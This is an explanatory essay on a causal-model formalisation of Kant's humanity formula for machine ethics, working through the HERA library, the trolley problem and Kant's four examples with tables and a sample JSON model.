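# Formalising Kant's categorical imperative with causal reasoning for machine decision-making

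## Kant's humanity formula and the causal tools used to encode it

The categorical imperative is the principle that Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) placed at the foundation of morality. It is an imperative because it is a command, and categorical because it applies regardless of what the agent wants. By contrast, "Save now if you mean to retire early" applies only to people who mean to retire early. Kant worded the principle in several ways. One of these, which philosophers call the humanity formula, forbids treating a person merely as a means.

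Machine ethics is the field that tries to build computers able to judge whether an action is right or wrong. A few of its researchers have tried to state Kant's principle precisely enough for a program to apply. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) did this for the humanity formula in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. Their program takes a small causal model of a choice, a list of whom the choice affects and a list of the agent's goals, and returns whether the action is permitted. Their aim was to make a usable tool for machine ethics, "not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant". By that standard, the tool may depart from Kant's text but should not give absurd verdicts.

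### The formula and its terms

Kant published the humanity formula in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). It requires each agent to treat humanity, whether in themselves or in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The quotation is from the modern translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains Kant's "humanity" as a set of capacities, chiefly the ability to direct one's own behaviour by reason and to adopt and pursue ends, rather than as the human species. People do not lose their humanity by behaving badly, so even a vicious criminal has a claim to basic respect. Philosophers have not settled whether the formula also protects human embryos, people in a persistent vegetative state or chimpanzees, and no program can settle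 it. Lindner and Bentzen give their program a list of moral patients (the persons, including the agent, whose treatment counts in judging the action), so whoever writes the list answers the question in advance.

Kant uses "end" in three senses, and the differences matter for programming the formula. The first is the everyday sense, a result to bring about, such as losing weight. The second is something people avoid acting against. Self-preservation is mostly an end of this kind, which people respect by, for instance, not picking fights with mobsters. The third is something realised in the activity itself, as someone whose end is to be a pianist realises it by playing. Humanity is an end in the second sense, because it limits what anyone may do in pursuit of other things. It is also an end in the third sense, something to develop in oneself and to further in others by helping with their projects,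 but it is not a result to be produced. Results are easiest for a computer model to store, however, and Lindner and Bentzen represent an agent's ends as a goal set, the consequences that the model lists as the point of the action, which is probably their largest departure from Kant.

Without the word "merely", the formula would forbid ordinary dealings that wrong no one, such as customers using waiters to get dinner and waiters using customers to earn tips. The encyclopedia's entry on Kant compares a taxi driver with a horse. A traveller may use either for transport, but must treat the driver in a way the driver could agree to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. Philosophers have offered several accounts of when using someone becomes using them merely as a means, many of them based on consent or shared ends. Kant allows no excuse for treating someone merely as a means. A surgeon who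 takes an unwilling person's organs to save five patients does exactly this, and saving the five does not justify it.

Avoiding mere use is not enough to satisfy the humanity formula. Someone who shows contempt for a stranger may not be using the stranger, but still fails to treat the stranger as an end. A program that checked only for mere use would not detect this failure.

### Maxims and duties

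Kant evaluates maxims, the principles on which people act. A maxim has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E", though for most purposes it can be treated as an action together with its purpose. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, shows why the purpose should be evaluated too by noting that a murderer and a surgeon with a willing patient can make the same cut with a knife. A plain rule against harming people needs an exception for surgery, and presumably others, whereas evaluating maxims takes the surgeon's purpose into account from the start.

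The universal-law formula, another wording of the categorical imperative, applies directly to maxims. It requires you to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. Kant claimed that this formula and the humanity formula express the same law, and scholars still dispute in what sense. On the most straightforward reading, the two formulas yield the same duties. If that reading is right, faithful programs for them should agree on every case, and any disagreement would mean that at least one program is wrong. Lindner and Bentzen take no position on how the formulas relate.

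Kant applied both formulas to the same four examples, which he chose to cover strict and wide duties, both to oneself and to others. A strict, or perfect, duty forbids a definite kind of act, while a wide, or imperfect, duty requires the agent to adopt an end but leaves open how far to pursue it. In the first example, a man in despair considers suicide to escape his suffering, which would violate a strict duty to himself. In the second, a man violates a strict duty to others by borrowing money on a promise of repayment that he knows he cannot keep. In the third, a man who is comfortably off neglects his talents for a life of pleasure, which violates a wide duty to himself. In the fourth, a prosperous man violates a wide duty to others by refusing to help people in hardship.

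A program that returns yes or no for a single act suits the first two examples but fits the others poorly, because they involve wide duties. A wide duty requires the agent to do something sometimes and to some extent, so one idle afternoon or one refusal to help does not break it.

### Why a test for means needs causes

Kant's definitions already involve causality. In the *Groundwork* he describes a means as what contains the ground of the possibility of an action whose effect is the end. A hammer is a means to hanging a picture because swinging it drives in the nail. Determining whether an agent uses a person as a means therefore requires knowing what causes what, and where that person fits in the causal chain.

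The encyclopedia's entry on treating persons as means describes an usher at a concert who sees a small child about to fall through a balcony railing and pushes a spectator aside to reach the child. Some philosophers say the usher has not used the spectator, because the spectator's presence contributes nothing to the rescue. A passenger who boards a bus to cross town does use the driver. The difference shows when one imagines the spectator and the driver absent, since the usher would then reach the child sooner but the passenger would not get across town.

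Causal models are used to answer what-if questions. They go back to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model can be used to predict the effects of interventions on a system and to work out which counterfactual claims about it are true, or how probable they are. Lindner and Bentzen use a simple kind without probabilities, in the style of the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern.

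### The light switch, worked by hand

Every variable in the models is boolean, either true or false. Action variables represent what the agent does, and exactly one of them is true in any situation. Background variables describe circumstances outside the agent's control. The modeller fixes the values of both kinds. Each consequence variable has a structural equation that determines its value from the other variables.

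Lindner and Bentzen introduce the machinery with someone who presses a light switch in order to read a book. The action is *press*, the background variable is *bulbBroken*, and there are two consequences, *lightOn* and *canReadBook*. The equations are:

```
lightOn     := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken
canReadBook := lightOn
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The light is on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and the person can read if the light is on. The sign := works in one direction only, since the light's state depends on the switch but not the reverse. Lindner and Bentzen also rule out loops, in which two variables would each depend on the other, so one can calculate every consequence in order, starting with those that depend only on actions and background.

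Suppose the agent presses the switch and the bulb works. Then *press* is true and *bulbBroken* is false, so *lightOn* is "true and not false", which is true, and *canReadBook* is true as well. (The printed example sets *press* to false here. That is a misprint, since the argument that follows requires it to be true.)

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding any equation it has, and the other variables are then recalculated. Setting *press* to false gives "false and not false" for *lightOn*, which is false, so *canReadBook* also becomes false. The second intervention in the table turns the light off directly, without changing the switch.

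| Situation | press | bulbBroken | lightOn | canReadBook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | true | false | true | true |
| Intervention: *press* set to false | false | false | false | false |
| Intervention: *lightOn* set to false | true | false | false | false |

In the last row, *press* is still true although the light is off. The original equations rule this out when the bulb works, but the intervention has suspended the equation for *lightOn*. The intervention affects the reading, which is downstream of the light, but not the switch, which is upstream. An observation is different, because someone who only saw that the room was dark would reasonably infer that nobody had pressed the switch.

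With interventions in hand, Lindner and Bentzen can define a but-for cause: something that happened, and without which the effect would not have happened. They write *y* ⇝ φ for "*y* is a but-for cause of φ". Two conditions have to hold:

1. *y* and φ are both true in the actual situation.
2. After an intervention that makes *y* false, φ is false.

Pressing the switch counts as a cause of being able to read, as the second row of the table shows, and so does the light, as the third row shows. The fact that the bulb is not broken is also a cause, since the person could not have read with a broken bulb. The definition does not rank these causes or single out the one a person would naturally mention. If the bulb had been broken all along, pressing the switch would not have been a cause, because the person could not have read and the first condition would fail.

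But-for causation is known to fail when either of two events would have been enough to produce the outcome, as Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge. Suppose an agent shoots a man who is about to die of poison. He would have died without the shot, so the shot is not a but-for cause of his death. If the model specifies only that he dies when shot or poisoned, the poison is not a but-for cause either. The disjunction "he was shot or he was poisoned" passes the test, but the definition does not allow disjunctions as causes. Halpern has developed subtler definitions for such cases. Lindner and Bentzen keep the simple one because, they say, their examples need nothing more.

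That is fair for their examples, but the weakness also matters for judging whether a person has been used. If a robber threatens two cashiers, either of whom can open the safe, and both obey, the threat is a but-for cause of the robber's getting the money. Neither cashier's compliance is a but-for cause, because the other's would have been enough, yet it would be strange to say that the robber used neither of them.

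### The principle of double effect

The principle of double effect, which is easy to confuse with the humanity formula, also depends on what causes what. It holds that an agent may accept a harm as a proportionate side effect of pursuing something good, but may not intend the harm or use it as a means. A side effect here is a foreseen consequence that is neither a goal nor a cause of a goal.

In a standard illustration, a pilot drops bombs solely to kill enemy combatants and foresees that innocent bystanders will be hurt. On one account in the encyclopedia's entry on treating persons as means, this pilot does not use the bystanders, since he does not intentionally do anything to them. A second pilot bombs the bystanders to frighten the enemy into surrender. If an intervention sets the bystanders' injuries to false and leaves everything else in place, the first pilot still hits the combatants,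 but the second gets no surrender. The injuries are therefore a but-for cause of the second pilot's goal, and the principle forbids his attack.

Whether the first pilot may go ahead depends on whether the harm is in proportion to the good. The causal structure cannot determine this, because no structural equation contains the necessary comparison of values.

Double effect concerns harm, whereas the humanity formula concerns use, and one can use a person without harming them. Double effect can also forbid an act that the formula permits. As Lindner and Bentzen read it, double effect strictly speaking never allows a harmful means to an end, even when the person harmed is the one who benefits. That reading would forbid amputating a man's leg to save his life, but their version of Kant's formula permits it. Bentzen had already applied double effect to the dilemmas of social robots in 2016.

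### Attempts since 1976

Moshe Kroy published a "partial formalization" of the categorical imperative in the journal *Kant-Studien* in 1976. It covered both the universal-law formula and the humanity formula, and used possible-world semantics, which interprets words such as "must" and "may" in terms of alternative ways the world could be. Singh (2022) notes in *Automated Kantian Ethics* that Kroy did not turn it into a program. Olson objects more fundamentally that Kroy formalised a version of the Golden Rule, which tells people not to do to others what they do not want done to themselves. That rule depends on what an agent wants, whereas Kant asked whether an agent *can* will a maxim as a law for everyone.

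Thirty years later, Thomas Powers took up the universal-law formula in an article for *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. In the abstract of the reprint, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), Powers recommends rule-based ethics to programmers because rules are computationally tractable, and describes three ways a machine might apply the formula. It could deduce actions from facts by ordinary logic. It could use nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Or it could treat moral deliberation as something like revising a set of beliefs to keep them coherent. According to Lindner and Bentzen, Powers did not work out a system for any of the three. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a nonmonotonic version of the categorical imperative written in answer set programming, a technique for deriving conclusions from rules that have exceptions.

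Lindner and Bentzen presented their work in Utrecht in July 2018, at a conference on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They chose causal models over Powers's options, thinking them better suited to a formula about means and ends. Their version of the humanity formula was among the first to run on a computer. It is part of HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a Python library that also contains other moral principles, so that a user can apply several of them to the same case.

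Kim, Hooker and Donaldson draw on both formulas in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021) without claiming to reproduce either. One of their principles, respect for autonomy, is rooted in the humanity formula. Under this principle, an agent must not adopt a plan that the agent must rationally believe to be inconsistent with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Logic supplies the condition a plan must meet, and observation, possibly by machine learning, establishes whether the plan meets it. The principle concerns whether two people can both carry out their plans, and it doesn't involve a chain of causes leading to a goal.

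The two most recent attempts return to the universal-law formula. Singh added it to a deontic logic inside Isabelle, a program that helps construct and check proofs, and Olson built a new logic with an operator for "causes". Olson also criticises Lindner and Bentzen's 2018 work for resting moral evaluation on "an informal and subjective notion of affect". The equations in their models determine what causes what, but the modeller has to specify by hand which of those events affect which people, and whether for better or worse.

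## How the causal test for treating someone merely as a means works

The equations for the light switch determine whether the room is bright enough to read in, but they don't include any people. Lindner and Bentzen add a list of who counts morally, what is good or bad for each of them, and the agent's goals. A program can then determine whether an action uses someone as a means, and whether the agent also acts for that person's sake.

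### The parts of the model

The result is called a Kantian causal agency model and has eight parts, (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W). The table fills in these parts for the standard trolley problem. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead.

| Part | What it holds | In the trolley case | Who supplies it |
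|---|---|---|---|
| A, actions | What the agent can do | *pull*, *refrain* | The modeller lists the options |
| B, background conditions | Circumstances outside the agent's control | None | The modeller lists them, and observation can set their values |
| C, consequences | Whatever else may happen | *survive1* to *survive6* | The modeller decides which events to include |
| F, structural equations | One equation per consequence | *survive1* to *survive5* := *pull*; *survive6* := ¬*pull* | The modeller, from knowledge of how trams and levers work |
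| G, goal sets | What each action is for | *survive1* to *survive5* for *pull*, nothing for *refrain* | The modeller, as a claim about the agent's purpose |
| P, moral patients | The persons who count | *person1* to *person6* | The modeller, as a moral decision |
| K, affect relation | Triples of an event, a person and a sign | (*survive1*, *person1*, +), (¬*survive1*, *person1*, −) and so on | The modeller, as a judgement of what is good for each person |
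| W, situations | Truth values for the actions and the background | *pull* true, or *refrain* true | Whoever puts the question to the program |

The program adds only the truth values of the consequences, which it calculates from F, and the causal relations, which it finds by intervening. An engineer could check the equations against a real tram, but there is no comparable way to check who belongs in P or what the bystander's goals actually are.

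Lindner and Bentzen's printed model has *pull* as its only action. Exactly one action must be true in every situation, so the model can't represent standing still, and the table therefore adds *refrain*. This follows *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), where refraining is an action that appears in no equation and so has no consequences. The printed list of patients, P, also omits the bystander, although the definition requires P to include the agent. This doesn't change the verdict, because nothing in the model is good or bad for the bystander.

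The 2017 models did not represent patients. They gave each outcome a number, such as −5 for the five deaths and −1 for the single death, and added the numbers up. Lindner and colleagues listed this as a limitation, because a principle could not take into account whether someone who suffers a harm also gets something in return. The affect relation K allows a principle to do so, but it does not use numbers. It records only a plus or a minus, so a death and a minor injury are both marked −.

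A Kantian causal agency model also describes the situation as the agent understands it. Lindner and Bentzen say that an agent uses a person only by knowingly affecting them, and they do not require the agent to consider people it was unaware of. A driver who doesn't know that a child is asleep in the back of the van therefore does not use the child, even if the trip harms them, and the test cannot determine whether the driver should have checked.

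### The definitions

Lindner and Bentzen write *v* ▷ *p* when the event *v* affects the person *p*, and add a plus or minus sign when it matters whether the effect is good or bad. (The printed definition looks up the wrong triple in K, one made of an action, a consequence and a sign. It should be an event, a person and a sign.) For an action *a*, the definitions come to this, with ∃ for "there is some", ∀ for "for every" and → for "if … then":

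```
End(p)     ∃g ( Goal(g) ∧ g ▷₊ p )  ∧  ∀g ( Goal(g) → ¬(g ▷₋ p) )
Means₁(p)  ∃v ( a ⇝ v  ∧  v ▷ p  ∧  ∃g ( v ⇝ g ∧ Goal(g) ) )
Means₂(p)  ∃v ( a ⇝ v  ∧  v ▷ p )
Permitted  ∀p ( Means(p) → End(p) )
```

Under the first line, an action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals is good for that person and none of its goals is bad for them. Benefits that are not among the action's goals do not count. A taxi ride earns the driver a fare, but it treats the driver as an end only if the driver's earnings are among the passenger's goals, and for most passengers they are not.

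The ban on harmful goals matters when an agent has several goals. Suppose a landlord renovates a flat both to give the tenant proper heating and to charge the tenant more. The heating is good for the tenant but the higher rent is bad, so the landlord does not treat the tenant as an end. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues give a shorter definition without this ban, under which the landlord does treat the tenant as an end. They refer readers to the 2018 paper for the full account, so the shorter version may be just an abbreviation.

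Under Reading 1, an action treats a person as a means if it causes some event *v* that affects the person and helps to cause one of the agent's goals. The effect on the person can be good or bad, so an agent can use people through something they enjoy. Under Reading 2, an action treats as a means anyone affected by the action or by anything it causes, whether or not that contributes to a goal. Lindner and Bentzen define Reading 2 using the "direct consequences" of an action, by which they mean everything the action is a but-for cause of, however many steps away. For example, being able to read is a direct consequence of pressing the switch, even though the light comes on in between.

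The last line is the test, and the modeller chooses which version of *Means* it uses. An action uses someone merely as a means when *Means* is true of that person and *End* is false, and one such person is enough to rule the action out. People the action does not affect need not be ends, so in this respect the rule is less demanding than Kant's.

Anyone who is a means on Reading 1 is also a means on Reading 2, because any event *v* that satisfies all three conditions in Reading 1 also satisfies the two that remain in Reading 2. Both readings define an end the same way, so any action that passes the test on Reading 2 also passes it on Reading 1.

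The proof depends on the formula and would fail for the sentence that introduces it in the paper, because that sentence omits the condition that the action must cause *v*. For example, a pickpocket might steal wallets from a crowd that a street musician has drawn. The crowd is good for the musician, and the pickpocket would get no wallets without it. The pickpocket uses the musician according to the sentence, but not according to the formula, because the crowd would have gathered anyway. Reading 2 agrees with the formula. Many people would say that the pickpocket takes advantage of the musician, which suggests that the looser wording captures something the formula misses.

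If an action achieves at least one of its goals, the two readings can differ only about people it reaches solely through side effects. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd for no reason, however, has an empty goal set. No event can help cause a goal, so the shooter has used nobody under Reading 1 but has used everyone the bullets hit under Reading 2.

### The trolley case on both readings

Suppose the bystander pulls the lever. The program first calculates what happens, and then repeats the calculation under interventions.

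| Situation | pull | survive1 | survive2 to survive5 | survive6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | true | true | true | false |
| Intervention: *pull* set to false | false | false | false | true |
| Intervention: *survive6* set to true | true | true | true | true |
| Intervention: *survive1* set to false | true | false | true | false |

The first two rows show that pulling the lever is a but-for cause of both the five people's survival and the sixth person's death. That death, ¬*survive6*, is the only thing in the model that happens to the sixth person, so whether the bystander uses that person on Reading 1 depends on whether the death helps to save anyone. The third row shows that it does not, because the five would still survive if the lever were pulled and the sixth person somehow survived. The bystander therefore does not use the sixth person on Reading 1, even though none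 of the bystander's goals is good for that person.

Reading 2 requires only that pulling the lever cause something that affects the sixth person, which it does. No goal of pulling is good for that person, so the bystander treats them merely as a means.

| | Means on Reading 1 | Means on Reading 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| *person1* to *person5* | yes | yes | yes |
| *person6* | no | yes | no |

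Reading 1 therefore permits pulling the lever and Reading 2 forbids it, as Lindner and Bentzen state in an earlier version of the paper. Both readings permit refraining, because an action that appears in no equation has no consequences. The bystander who does nothing therefore uses nobody, even though five people die.

These verdicts require a slightly generous reading of the definitions, in which *v* can be a negated variable as well as a variable. The definitions mention only variables, and the sixth person's death is the negation of one, so the formula for Reading 2, taken literally, would ignore the death and permit pulling the lever. Lindner and Bentzen clearly mean to include negations, since they put ¬*survive1* in the affect relation. A modeller can also avoid the problem by adding a variable for each death.

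Neither reading depends on how many people are on each track. Suppose pulling the lever saves one person and kills five. Reading 1 still permits it, because the five deaths don't help bring about the rescue. The principle of double effect, as Lindner and colleagues programmed it in 2017, permits the original switch but would forbid this one, because it requires the good to outweigh the harm. Reading 2 errs in the opposite direction, because it forbids pulling the lever to save a million people if the only harm is a bruise to someone whom none of the goals benefits.

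The formal definition of a model also leaves a loophole, because it doesn't require an action to achieve its goals or even make them possible. If the modeller adds *survive6* to the goals of pulling the lever, one of the goals is good for the sixth person. The bystander then treats the sixth person as an end and passes the test on Reading 2, even though pulling the lever kills that person. Lindner and Bentzen's informal description would block this, since it includes goals among an action's consequences. Dennis and colleagues block it formally by counting something as a goal only if the action causes it.

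### What the authors set out to do

Lindner and Bentzen describe their work as a "rational reconstruction", a restatement of what they take to be Kant's central ideas in the language of causal models. This is a weaker claim than a theory of what Kant meant, which could hardly both permit and forbid the same pull of a lever. The reconstruction had to be explicit enough to judge specific actions in specific situations.

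They see an advantage in the formal approach because writing down both readings shows exactly where the readings differ, and they leave the choice to the modeller. They think Reading 1 is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, while Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of a Kantian ethics. They summarise the humanity formula as requiring an action's goal to include every rational being the action affects, which fits Reading 2 much better than Reading 1.

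Lindner and Bentzen hope their theory will help people compare moral views on difficult cases, and having both readings is useful for that. They also hope to see it used in self-driving cars and care robots. But a car has to do one thing or the other, so someone would have to choose a reading beforehand, and the paper offers no argument for either.

### Goals that cause themselves

In the table of verdicts, the five people whom the bystander saves count as means on Reading 1. This is odd, because nobody would say that rescuers use the people they rescue. The verdict follows from the definition of a but-for cause, which makes every event that happens a but-for cause of itself. For example, if *survive1* is true, it meets both conditions for being a cause of itself, since setting *survive1* to false makes *survive1* false.

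HERA's later software makes the same assumption explicit. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019) describes a component that discards any combination of facts in which something fails to cause itself.

The first person's survival therefore causes a goal, namely itself. It also affects the first person, and pulling the lever causes it, so all three conditions of Reading 1 hold. The five are not treated merely as means, though, because they are also ends.

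Lindner and Bentzen say an action may fail their test because it uses a person whom its goals leave out, or because the agent pursues a goal that harms someone. On Reading 1, the second reason works only because goals count as causes of themselves. Suppose a man burns down a rival's house to make the rival miserable, in a model where the misery is the only thing that affects the rival. In ordinary speech, he does not use the rival as a means, because the misery is itself his goal. If goals did not cause themselves, the formula would not count the rival as a means either, and Reading 1 would permit the arson. Since they do, the misery counts as a cause of the goal, which makes the rival a means, and the action fails because no goal is good for the rival. The program reaches the right verdict, but only by using "means" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include people whom a goal harms.

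The same reasoning also rules out much milder behaviour. A chess player plays to win, and a modeller might reasonably record that the win is bad for the opponent. The player then has a goal that harms someone, so both readings forbid the winning move. The modeller cannot record that losing is only slightly bad. If the modeller instead makes the opponent's disappointment a separate consequence and leaves it out of the goals, Reading 1 permits the move but Reading 2 still forbids it.

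An action counts as a cause of itself, so both readings take into account whether performing it is good or bad for someone. But the action does not have to be one of the agent's goals. In their 2017 models, Lindner and colleagues did require this, because every agent had to intend the action it performed. If the Kantian models had kept that rule, the test would forbid a man from having his leg amputated to save his life, because the amputation would be a goal that harms him.

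### From a file to a verdict in HERA

To use the test, a person first writes the model out as a text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. Lindner and Möllney use a smaller trolley case with one person on each track. In the layout that Lindner and Bentzen print for their own example, with a variable for the death on the side track, that case would look like this:

```
{
  "actions": ["pull", "refrain"],
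  "background": [],
  "consequences": ["save1", "die2"],
  "patients": ["person1", "person2"],
  "mechanisms": {"save1": "pull", "die2": "pull"},
  "affects": {"pull": [], "refrain": [],
              "save1": [["person1", "+"]],
              "die2": [["person2", "-"]]},
  "goals": {"pull": ["save1"], "refrain": []}
}
```

The "mechanisms" are the structural equations. The file contains everything except the situation, which the user supplies in Python by setting one action to true when loading the file. HERA then computes the consequences. When *pull* is true, both *save1* and *die2* are true.

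The core of the library is a model checker, a program that determines whether a formula is true in a given model. Each moral principle in HERA consists of one or more formulas, and an action is permissible when they are true in the situation where the agent performs it. The lists of events, persons and goals are finite, so the checker can replace "there is some *v*" with a long "or" and "for every *p*" with a long "and", then test each piece. For example, a single intervention on *die2* shows that the second person's death does not contribute to any goal, so HERA should permit pulling on Reading 1 and forbid it on Reading 2, as in the larger case. The user can also ask whether a particular person is a means or an end, which helps trace a surprising verdict to an entry in the file.

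*Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* (Möllney, 2019), a bachelor's thesis from Freiburg, prints the code for HERA's simplest principle, which permits an action if it is good or neutral in itself. The code is a short Python class containing one formula, that the action's value is at least zero, and a command that runs the model checker to test whether the formula is true. To add a principle, a programmer mostly has to write down its conditions, because the checking stays the same.

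Because each verdict comes from a formula, HERA can also extract reasons for it. Lindner and Möllney define a sufficient reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason as a fact without which the verdict would change. Their example is a principle that forbids causing harm. It permits standing still in the small trolley case, and a necessary reason is that standing still does not cause the first person's death. HERA takes its facts from the file, so it can report that the agent had no goal that was good for the second person, but it cannot check whether the modeller described the agent's goals correctly.

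The library is now on GitHub in Python and Prolog versions, according to the University of Edinburgh course slides *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session*. Students on the course write their own models for two of the paper's examples.

*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, a 2018 poster by Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, applies the Kantian test alongside other principles. In its example, Christmas is near and a mother has not yet wrapped the presents. The home's computer could turn on a video game, which is bad for the child but keeps the child quiet. If it does only that, the mother will watch her favourite television programme. This option has the highest total utility, so it is the utilitarian choice. If the computer also reminds her about the presents, she will wrap them. The child's quiet makes the wrapping possible, but the child also benefits from the presents, so the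 poster gives this as the Kantian choice. The principle of double effect favours doing nothing, because both other options use something bad for the child to achieve something good.

Dennis and colleagues reuse the example but make playing the game good for the child. The Kantian verdicts stay the same, because under Reading 1, whether someone is treated as a means doesn't depend on whether the effect on them is good or bad. The computer may turn on the game so that a parent can wrap presents, but not so that a parent can watch television. The objection from double effect no longer applies, because the plan doesn't depend on anything bad.

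The poster's "Kantian choice" needs some qualification, since doing nothing also passes the test. Dennis and colleagues point out that the Kantian principle only rules options out and doesn't rank those that remain. On a quiet evening, a computer guided by it alone would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. For their tests, they used the utilitarian principle to choose among the options that passed the Kantian test. They then proved automatically that such an agent always goes on to evacuate the house if it believes there is a fire. This result depends largely on the utilitarian step, since the Kantian test gives the agent no reason to prefer evacuating to turning on the lights.

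## What the test says about Kant's own examples

Lindner and Bentzen try their test on all four of Kant's examples and on two cases of their own, an amputation and a gift of flowers. They conclude that the test deals well with the strict duties, partly with the duty to help others, and not yet with the duty to develop one's talents. This is a fair summary of the verdicts, but the reasons need checking too, because a program that reaches Kant's verdict for a different reason may disagree with him when the case changes slightly.

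The table gives the models, with some variable names shortened. Each verdict holds on both readings of "means".

| Case | Structural equations | Affect relation | Goals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | *dead* := *suicide* | (*suicide*, Bob, +) | *dead* | forbidden |
| Amputation | *survives* := *amputate* | (*amputate*, Bob, −), (*survives*, Bob, +) | *survives* | permitted |
| False promise | *keeps* := *borrow* | (*borrow*, Bob, +), (*borrow*, Alice, −), (*keeps*, Bob, +), (*keeps*, Alice, −) | *keeps* | forbidden |
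| Flowers | *aliceHappy* := *give*; *celiaHappy* := *aliceHappy* | (*aliceHappy*, Alice, +), (*celiaHappy*, Celia, +) | *celiaHappy* | forbidden |
| Drowning | *drown* := *accident* ∧ ¬*rescue* | (*drown*, Alice, −), (¬*drown*, Alice, +) | ¬*drown* for *rescue*, none for *refrain* | both actions permitted |

### Suicide and amputation

In the first model, Bob considers suicide because he is in great pain. The act affects him and brings about its goal, so he is a means. He is not an end, because the only goal is his death, and the affect relation does not list death as benefiting him. Lindner and Bentzen explain that death destroys Bob and so cannot be good for him. The result is the same whether the act itself is marked as affecting him positively or negatively.

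Kant gives another reason in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. He argues that someone who kills himself to escape a burdensome condition uses a person merely as a means to keeping life bearable while it lasts, and that a person is not a thing to dispose of. The model omits the end Kant has in mind, which is relief. Its verdict depends on whether the man gains anything, which is irrelevant to Kant's argument.

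The amputation shows why the difference matters. Losing a leg is bad for Bob, but surviving is good for him and is his goal, so the test permits the operation. Lindner and Bentzen say that Kant allows this too, but in the *Groundwork* he puts the question off. He answers it in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he accepts the removal of a dead or dying organ that endangers life. He condemns a man who submits to castration to make an easier living as a singer, calling it partial self-murder.

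The singer's case has the same causal model as the amputation, apart from the names. In both, an operation that is bad for the patient causes a result that is good for him and is his goal, so the test must permit both operations. Kant distinguishes them by the threat to life, but the model gives survival and a comfortable income the same plus sign.

Kant also condemns giving away a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's mouth. The test forbids this too, since the extraction is bad for the donor and the goal benefits only the recipient. By the same reasoning, it forbids giving blood if the modeller counts the needle prick as bad for the donor and the donor's only goal is the patient's recovery.

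### The false promise

Bob borrows $100 from Alice, meaning to keep it forever. Borrowing is bad for Alice and brings about Bob's goal, so Bob treats her as a means. She fails both conditions for being treated as an end, because none of Bob's goals is good for her and his only goal is bad for her.

The model does not represent a promise, what Bob tells Alice or what she believes. The action is called *borrow*, but the program attaches no meaning to the name and would return the same verdict for *steal*. Kant would accept that, since he adds that attacks on people's freedom and property use them merely as means even more plainly. He would presumably object that the test also forbids honest dealings. Suppose Bob tells Alice that he will never be able to repay her, and she lets him have the money anyway. Bob still ends up with $100 and Alice is still $100 poorer, so the entries stay the same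 and the test still forbids him to take it. A modeller could delete Alice's minus signs on the ground that she gave willingly, but the modeller would then be making the moral judgement before the program runs.

An ordinary loan also fails the test. If Bob borrows the $100 to pay his rent and intends to repay it on Friday, going without the money until then is slightly bad for Alice, and paying Bob's rent does nothing for her. She is therefore a means and not an end. She would be an end if Bob borrowed the money partly so that she would get it back, but nobody borrows for that reason.

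For Kant, the borrower wrongs the lender because the lender cannot agree to how he is being treated. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), explains that he cannot agree because he is deceived about what the borrower is really after. A lie can also benefit the person deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which you lie to the witness of a crime so that she will unknowingly pass the lie on to the criminal, who would otherwise kill her. She cannot agree to a plan she knows nothing about, yet some philosophers deny that you use her merely as a means. Your treatment of her passes the test because her survival is your goal. That may well be the right verdict, but the program reaches it without representing the lie.

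### Flowers for Alice

Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Alice's happiness is good for her and helps to cause Celia's happiness, which is Bob's goal, but it is not itself a goal. Alice is therefore a means and not an end, and the gift fails the test. If the modeller adds *aliceHappy* to the goals, the gift passes, although Alice gets the same flowers and pleasure.

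Lindner and Bentzen call the original gift immoral. They point out that utilitarianism would permit it, since it has good consequences for everyone, and so would the principle of double effect, since nothing bad serves as a means to anything good. As far as they knew, no other moral principle formalised at the time could condemn an action that is bad for nobody.

The encyclopedia describes an elderly salesman who threatens to tell the whole office that his manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. Almost everyone there already knows. She takes the threat as a bad joke and gives him the leads, which company policy entitles him to. Some philosophers think he has treated her merely as a means, and so wronged her without harming her, while others think he has only shown a bad attitude. We can't express this disagreement using a principle that considers only harm.

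The causal test does not help much with the salesman either. Unless the modeller identifies something good or bad for the manager in handing over a list, the affect relation does not include her, so she is not a means. Alice likewise counts as a means only because she enjoys the flowers. Suppose she cares nothing for flowers but smiles out of politeness, and the smile delights Celia. Then nothing in the model affects Alice and the test permits Bob to go ahead, though it is hard to see why her indifference should make the gift acceptable.

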